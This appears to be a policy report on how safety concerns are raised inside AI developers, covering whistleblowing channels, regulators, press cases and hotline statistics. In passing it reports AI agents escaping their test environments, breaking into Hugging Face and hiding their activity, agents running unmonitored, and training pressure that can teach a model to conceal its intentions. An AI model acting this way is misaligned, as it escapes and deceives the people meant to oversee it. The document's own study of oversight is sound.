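| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Two employees emailed top executives | The tests had to keep to the release schedule | Reason not reported; the story followed the break-in | Congress learned of the warnings; OpenAI had already slowed some work |
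| OpenAI's security, 2022–26 | Staff told leaders and the board | Some staff concluded that competition came first | Reason not reported; the story followed an alleged spying case | OpenAI moved engineers to security before the story |
| Coxon, 2026 | No internal complaint reported | None reported | He objected to the race itself | Calls for new laws; a city council hearing |
| Unreleased models, 2026 | Staff debated whether to release or train them | Both companies described steps that could slow them down | Fear that executives would put profits first | Too early to tell |

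None of these cases is known to have begun with a report made under California's SB 53 or sent to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most powerful AI models. People may have made such reports without the public knowing, since the reports are confidential and California's first yearly figures aren't due until 2027.

### Last resort or first choice

One reading of the table is that people talk to reporters when the internal channel has failed them. This fits Jones best, since he asked Microsoft for the same changes for months. It also fits the two OpenAI employees, who told the people in charge and got a clear refusal. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), written by three people including the head of AIWI, goes further and argues that a company under voluntary rules shares only what it wants to. It points out that OpenAI disclosed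 the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch and his co-authors have an obvious interest in outside disclosure. OpenAI also later published a long technical report and let METR and Redwood examine its records, but the order of events supports Koch's argument.

Some people may also go public first because no channel covers their concern. Coxon's complaint is the clearest example. Competing with OpenAI doesn't break Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company's noncompliance line wouldn't cover the complaint. OpenAI's wider policy might cover a concern about the pace of development, but Compliance could again close it as a business decision.

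Even an excellent internal channel couldn't have given Coxon what he wanted, because if Anthropic had agreed with him and stopped, OpenAI and the others could have carried on. Only governments, or several companies acting together, could slow the whole race, so it made sense for him to address the public. A developer shouldn't treat that kind of disclosure as proof that its internal channel has failed.

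The emails about monitoring fall between the two. The employees asked a technical question about how well OpenAI was monitoring its models, and the executives answered by citing the release schedule. The executives could have asked how much time and money proper monitoring would take, then decided whether the schedule could accommodate it. A manager who answers every technical concern by appealing to strategy will eventually convince staff that strategy is the problem, and the company will then have no channel for their concerns.

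Developers could narrow this gap with little effort by having the board answer one question on strategy from staff in writing each quarter, chosen by a vote. That wouldn't satisfy Coxon, but some of Mills's sources might have preferred a written answer from a director to an anonymous interview. Employees probably want this, judging by how many at OpenAI signed the petition to pace AI development.

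These cases can't show how often internal channels fail, because the press rarely hears about concerns that were handled well, such as a tester's email that led a manager to fix a filter. Suppose a developer receives 100 safety concerns in a year, handles 95 well, and two of the other five end up in a newspaper. The public would hear about the same two failures if the developer had received only five concerns and mishandled them all.

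Some failures stay hidden as well. People who have signed strict agreements, or who watched OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October, may say nothing to anyone. Reporters also have more reason to look for old warnings after something goes wrong. If OpenAI's agents had stayed inside their test environment, the two employees' emails would probably still be unread in an archive, along with any similar emails whose warnings turned out to be mistaken.

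### What regulators, legislators and journalists can do

Regulators have the strongest powers but rarely act quickly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. The Attorney General's office had subpoenaed OpenAI, which told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI otherwise sent mostly blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

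OpenAI disputes that account. It said in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) that it had engaged constructively with the office, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The state wants a judge to stop the practices it calls unfair, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but an order changing how the company runs its tests would matter far more than the penalties.

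An insider can help most when the state is requesting documents. If the state subpoenas "all documents about security incidents", the company can argue about what counts as an incident. An employee who knows that a particular email exists, and roughly when it was sent, can help the state ask for it. Whether the law protects the employee depends on the conditions in SB 53 and the other whistleblower statutes.

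The EU AI Office's powers are better suited to a launch dispute. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It also has an encrypted tool for anonymous whistleblowers. But it enforces the AI Act, so the tester with the broken filter would have to explain which duty the launch would breach. American agencies have narrower roles. The FTC can investigate companies that deceive customers, and the SEC can investigate companies that mislead investors, but neither approves models. The FTC confirmed receiving Jones's letter but declined to comment further.

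Legislators can ask questions in public, hold hearings and change the law, but they often can't make a company answer. According to the follow-up letter from Greg Casar's office, when he asked OpenAI about the break-in, the company referred him to a conference talk, a blog post, its technical reports and the outside reviews. He told both OpenAI and Anthropic that their failure to hand over what lawmakers had asked for was "deeply concerning", and gave them until 15 September to do better. He could not force them to comply, because he was in the minority party and the majority controls committee subpoenas. His party takes over the majority in January 2027.

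Lawmakers also rely on the press to learn what to ask about. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, a statement from Richard Blumenthal's office, announced a request for OpenAI's records after The New York Times reported new details about how the agents had hidden their activity. Campaign groups use disclosures too. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety standards. They listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserve attention, but not among their minimum demands.

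Journalists can act within days, even if no law was broken. They can check an employee's story against emails and other sources, put it to the company before publication, and leave the employee's name out. But they can't order anyone to do anything, and whistleblower laws seldom protect people who go to them first. A reporter who promises anonymity also can't stop the company from searching its own logs for whoever opened a leaked file. The employee also gives up control of the story. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw a product, but readers mostly heard about the most shocking pictures it made.

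A lawsuit can also bring a dispute to outsiders. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued, alleging that the company had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). A court can force a company to hand over internal records, but only after the employee has lost the job and usually long after the product has launched.

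None of these recipients is likely to stop the launch alone in the nine days the tester has left. A report to the Attorney General would at least create a dated record of the warning, and the company might take its own review more seriously if it knew the state had a copy. Going to the press before the launch could bring pressure faster, but it could also tell criminals that the filter is weak just as the model becomes available.

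### Getting advice first

People often have to decide whom to tell while they are frightened, short of time and unsure whether they are right. A few organisations outside the companies help with that choice. AIWI's Third Opinion service, for example, lets insiders anonymously put questions to experts whom they and AIWI choose together. A tester couldn't reveal the confidential finding that "the filter in Model K fails six times out of ten", but could ask how often a filter against cyberattack requests would have to fail before the expert would delay a release.

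The answer might well change what the tester does. If two experts say such filters fail often and developers rely on other safeguards, the tester can check those safeguards before accusing anyone. If both are alarmed, the tester has a better reason to take a career risk. But an answer that takes a week would use up most of the time left.

AIWI's Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with specialist nonprofits and with lawyers who work for free. A lawyer can explain who an insider can report to with legal protection in this case, and how to document a concern without taking files that would give the company a reason to dismiss the insider. Psst.org, another nonprofit, lets technology whistleblowers leave information in an encrypted store, where its staff can look for other people with the same concern. That would suit the 12 people who understand the filter, since any of them might be waiting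 for someone else to speak first.

AIWI also suggests asking three questions before using an internal channel: whether senior management already knows about the problem, whether fixing it would help or hurt the company's commercial aims, and how the company has treated people who spoke up before, according to colleagues, press coverage and court filings. If the tester's executives have never seen the failure rate, an internal report could work the same day. If they have seen it and chosen to keep the launch date, as the two OpenAI employees found, another email will probably get the same answer. The tester should then ask for that answer in writing and call the lawyer while there are still several days left.

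## Measuring whether staff use the channel and whether it works

A tester deciding whether to file a report would like to know what happened to people who filed one before, but AI developers publish almost nothing that would help. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which openly calls for more transparency, rates six developers on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing systems, and none of the six published outcomes. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers in 2025, it asked 16 questions about their whistleblowing policies but did not ask how many reports they received.

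### Zero reports at Anthropic

The only usage figure that a leading developer is known to have given is zero. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or on anything it relied on, such as the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance "related to sabotage risks or mitigations", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

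That answer leaves out reports about biological weapons or missed deadlines, and anything staff raised in Slack, where one Anthropic employee said they would normally take a concern. METR had little opportunity to check the answer. Anthropic let it interview staff about a separate list of technical questions, but METR had managed to speak to only one employee by the time it published. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

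Anthropic had to correct one of its technical answers. It first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This may not have broken any rule, so staff may have had nothing to file. But it came to light because an outsider asked a specific question, and the noncompliance line had received no report about it. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that a claim to have found none would be more convincing.

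Later documents add little. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a section on how outside users can report problems but none on reports from staff. The 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters affected platforms that, according to Constantin, roughly 50,000 people could use. The gap was open when Anthropic gave METR the figure of zero, though that figure covered only sabotage. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses other problems that Anthropic disclosed in its August report, including AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. It would be very useful to know whether any employee had reported these problems first. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it about its models' break-ins during tests. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office listed this among the questions that Anthropic had not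 fully answered.

### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading developers and reports that a large share of them didn't know about or didn't understand their company's internal system. In an anonymous survey, one insider wrote that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing.

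AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, so "a large share" could mean six people out of ten or 60 out of 100. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing nonprofit may also distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. These answers are a good reason for a developer to run its own survey, but they don't show how common the problem is.

Employees may feel pressured when their own company surveys them. For its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of them thought so, but five had originally said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the follow-up might have put pressure on them. They may instead have misread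 the question originally. But if staff can feel pressure over a technical forecast, they will surely feel more over a question such as "do you trust the Responsible Scaling Officer?" An outside firm should run surveys about the concern channel, and nobody at the company should be able to contact individual respondents about their answers.

### Hotline records from other industries

Other industries have far more data. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines, and covered some 15 years, according to Fox, who interviewed Welch. They recorded how much information each report contained, how closely managers reviewed it, how long the review took and what the managers concluded. They then compared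 how actively each company used its system with its later legal troubles.

A company whose use of its internal reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 9.1% less in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The link was stronger over three years.

In their summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch concluded that many reports don't necessarily indicate more problems, which is the safest lesson. They added that a high volume indicates an effort by management to get ahead of problems, but that is harder to establish from a correlation. A well-run company may have both a busy hotline and few lawsuits because it treats people decently, in which case a badly run one couldn't get the same result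 just by advertising its hotline. The researchers' findings lend some support to this explanation. In a passage quoted by Internal Auditor, they reported that companies with weak governance, weak internal controls or rapid growth were less likely to use their systems actively. AI developers have grown rapidly, so they may also be less likely to use theirs actively.

The reports in the study also differ from safety concerns about AI releases. The largest group concerned human resources, according to Fox, and the outcomes studied were lawsuits and settlements. An engineer's objection to a lawful launch might never lead to a lawsuit or a settlement.

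Still, the study is good evidence against aiming for zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling anyone about the hotline. Stubben and Welch wrote in an article for NAVEX that many leadership teams had told compliance officers their goal was zero.

### How many reports to expect

NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations for 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees, a record for NAVEX's yearly benchmarks. Organisations took longer to close cases than the year before, and investigators substantiated a slightly smaller share of reports.

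At the median rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would receive about 83 reports a year:

5,000 × 1.65 ÷ 100 = 82.5

Few of the 83 reports would be about models. The largest category in NAVEX's 2024 data was workplace civility, such as belittling colleagues, with a median of 17.7% of reports, according to JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures*. At that rate, about 15 of the 83 would be about civility. About half of the 83 would probably be anonymous. Littler, an employment law firm, cites a NAVEX figure of about 52% for the United States, and Law Debenture's *The Safecall 2026 Whistleblowing Benchmark Report* (2026) gives 56% for the customers of another hotline provider.

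Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 83 reports concerned the safety of a model or its release. Nobody has published the real share. The developer would get about four such reports a year. If they arrived at random, more than a third of quarters would pass without one even though staff were using the channel normally, so a board shouldn't conclude much from a quarter with no safety reports. A year without one would be more surprising, with a probability of under 2%.

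The benchmark is rough. Morrison (2026) notes in *Benchmarking* that NAVEX includes only organisations that received at least ten reports. A company with 200 employees therefore enters the data only if it gets at least five reports per 100 people, three times the median. Excluding companies with fewer reports raises the median. Rates also vary by location. The European rate in 2024 was 0.67 reports per 100 people (NAVEX, 2025), and at that rate the same developer would expect about 34 reports. NAVEX also has a commercial reason to present a high volume of reports as healthy. Stubben and Welch's results support that view, but they used NAVEX's data.

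A developer with 20 reports instead of 83 should therefore ask why, but it shouldn't set 83 as a target, because managers can raise the count by logging complaints that have nothing to do with safety.

### What silence can show

A lack of reports is more informative if the developer knows how many employees had concerns. Suppose 20 employees had a serious safety concern last year and none of them used the channel. If each had a probability *p* of using it, the chance that none would is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one in seven employees with a serious concern would use the channel, which is a very poor rate.

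If only three people had a serious concern, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 63%, so their silence would be consistent with a channel that most people would use. If nobody had a concern, silence is not evidence about the channel either way. Anthropic's count of zero could fit any of these cases, because nobody has published how many of its staff were worried about sabotage.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently. If the 20 agreed that one of them would file, but that person lost their nerve, the developer has learned about one decision rather than 20.

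A developer can find out how many staff needed the channel by adding two questions to an anonymous survey: "In the past year, did you have a serious concern about a model or a release?" and "What did you do about it?" Staff who told their manager and had the problem fixed the same day didn't need the channel, so the developer should leave them out of the count. It should worry about those who told nobody and still have the concern.

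### The 75% and the 95%

Campaigners often cite two figures from American securities cases to show that internal reporting is both important and dangerous. When Anthropic published its noncompliance policy, AIWI wrote that 75% of successful whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had first reported internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who had done so.

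AIWI's open call traces the 75% figure to the SEC's 2021 annual report to Congress, which describes people who received an award for information they gave the SEC. The figure therefore leaves out employees who had no reason to go to the SEC because a manager fixed the problem, as well as people who gave up. It shows that many successful whistleblowers tried their company first, but not how many people with a concern do so.

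The source of the 95% figure is less clear. AIWI attributes it to cases documented by the SEC, but the similar figure from Kohn and colleagues covers federal whistleblower laws in general. Either way, the figure is the share of retaliation victims who had reported internally, whereas a tester wants to know what share of internal reporters suffer retaliation.

Suppose 1,000 people raise concerns, 950 inside the company and 50 directly with a regulator, and one in ten in each group suffers retaliation. Internal reporters would then make up 95 of the 100 victims, even though both routes are equally risky.

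It is tempting to combine the two figures. If 75% of people report internally but make up 95% of the victims, their risk is more than six times that of people who go straight outside:

(0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 6.3

But the two percentages describe different groups, and the result depends heavily on the first. If 98% of all people with concerns raised them internally first, the same formula would make internal reporting less than half as risky as external reporting. Even a correct ratio wouldn't give the tester's chance of retaliation, because neither figure includes the people who reported a problem and kept their jobs, pay and projects, and only the companies have those records.

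### Six measures

A developer could learn most of what it needs from six measures. The thresholds below are judgements rather than established standards.

| Measure | How to collect it | A bad value |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | In an anonymous survey, ask safety staff and contractors to find the channel and name who receives reports | More than one in five can't do so within two minutes |
| Time to answer | Compare the date of the first real answer with the launch date | Any answer that comes after the launch |
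| Decisions changed | Record each result: a retest, a repair, a narrower release, a delay, or no change and why | No change in two years, or no record |
| Reporter satisfaction | Ask each reporter whether the answer dealt with their evidence | Most of those who lost the argument say it didn't |
| Later careers | After 12 months, compare reporters' ratings, pay, projects and departures with their teammates' | Reporters do worse, and the company can't explain why |
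| Test reports | Have an outside evaluator file a realistic report with a known answer | The recipient misses the flaw, takes more than nine days, or tries to identify the author |

Staff awareness of the channel is the easiest thing to measure, but it is also the most easily overrated. Nearly all of the Boeing staff surveyed in 2016 knew how to report undue pressure, but many worried about the consequences. The developer's survey should therefore ask separately whether staff are afraid to report. The developer also shouldn't use attendance at whistleblower training as a measure if managers can see who attended.

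Average response times can hide late answers to the concerns that matter most. If a company answers eight minor questions in two days and two launch concerns three weeks after release, its median response time is still two days. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy provides for an acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90. The company could meet all three deadlines and still answer the tester with the broken filter 81 days after the launch. Comparing the date of each answer with the launch date would reveal such delays.

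Changing a decision doesn't always improve it, and a good channel will reject some objections. But if years pass without a concern leading to a retest or a narrower release, either every concern was mistaken or the developer is ignoring them. It would also be worrying if every concern changed a decision, because that would suggest that staff raise only the concerns they are certain will succeed. The share of reports that investigators substantiate, which NAVEX tracks, is less useful for launches because there may be nothing to substantiate if everyone followed the rules.

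Satisfaction surveys should measure what staff think of the answer they received separately from what they think of the outcome. The tester might be furious that the launch went ahead but agree that the CEO read the retest and explained the decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned a lot by asking objectors whether it had fully considered their views. Anonymous reporters can answer the same question through the hotline.

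Career outcomes matter most to people deciding whether to report, but the developer will have very few cases to measure. Suppose four people report and two leave within a year, at a company where 15% of staff leave annually. Even if reporting had no effect on departures, there would be about an 11% chance of at least two of the four leaving. The developer should therefore have an independent reviewer examine each departure, as well as comparing departure rates.

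Test reports check how the company handles concerns in practice. Soltes (2020) used this approach in *Paper Versus Practice*, a field investigation of companies' integrity hotlines. At an AI developer, a director should commission the test because it also evaluates the board-appointed recipient. The evaluator could take a result showing a known weakness in an old model, put it in a folder of test records, and report it anonymously. The director can then see whether anyone opened the raw result, whom they consulted and how long they took. False alarms waste time and can annoy people, so the company should tell staff that it runs one or two tests a year, keep the tests away from real launches, and reveal each one afterwards.

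### Publishing the results

AIWI wants developers to publish measures like these, and says International Chamber of Commerce guidelines encourage doing so. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Among AI developers, Anthropic has come closest to such a commitment. In its December 2025 policy, it promised to "measure and verify compliance" through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, though it didn't promise to publish the results.

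There are reasonable objections to publishing report counts. A line such as "one report about cyber safeguards, third quarter" could let colleagues narrow the source to the three people who understood the filter. Journalists might also treat a company with 60 reports as more dangerous than one with two, although Stubben and Welch's results suggest that the opposite could be true. An executive who expects such coverage has a reason to discourage reports.

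A developer can deal with the first objection by publishing once a year, leaving out the names of models and teams, and writing "fewer than five" for small categories. It would give the full figures to the board and, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Publishing survey results next to the number of reports would help with the second objection, because two reports are a good sign if three people at the company had unresolved concerns, but not if 40 did.

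Outsiders also need some assurance that the figures are true. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of its main RSP procedures, and the reviewers could compare the published totals with the log of reports without seeing any names. They could also ask METR's question every year, without restricting it to sabotage.

A useful entry might be only three sentences: "In our anonymous survey, 24 of 430 safety staff and contractors had a serious concern that ordinary discussion did not resolve. Eleven of them used the channel, and nine got an answer before launch. We changed five releases, and an outside reviewer checked these figures."
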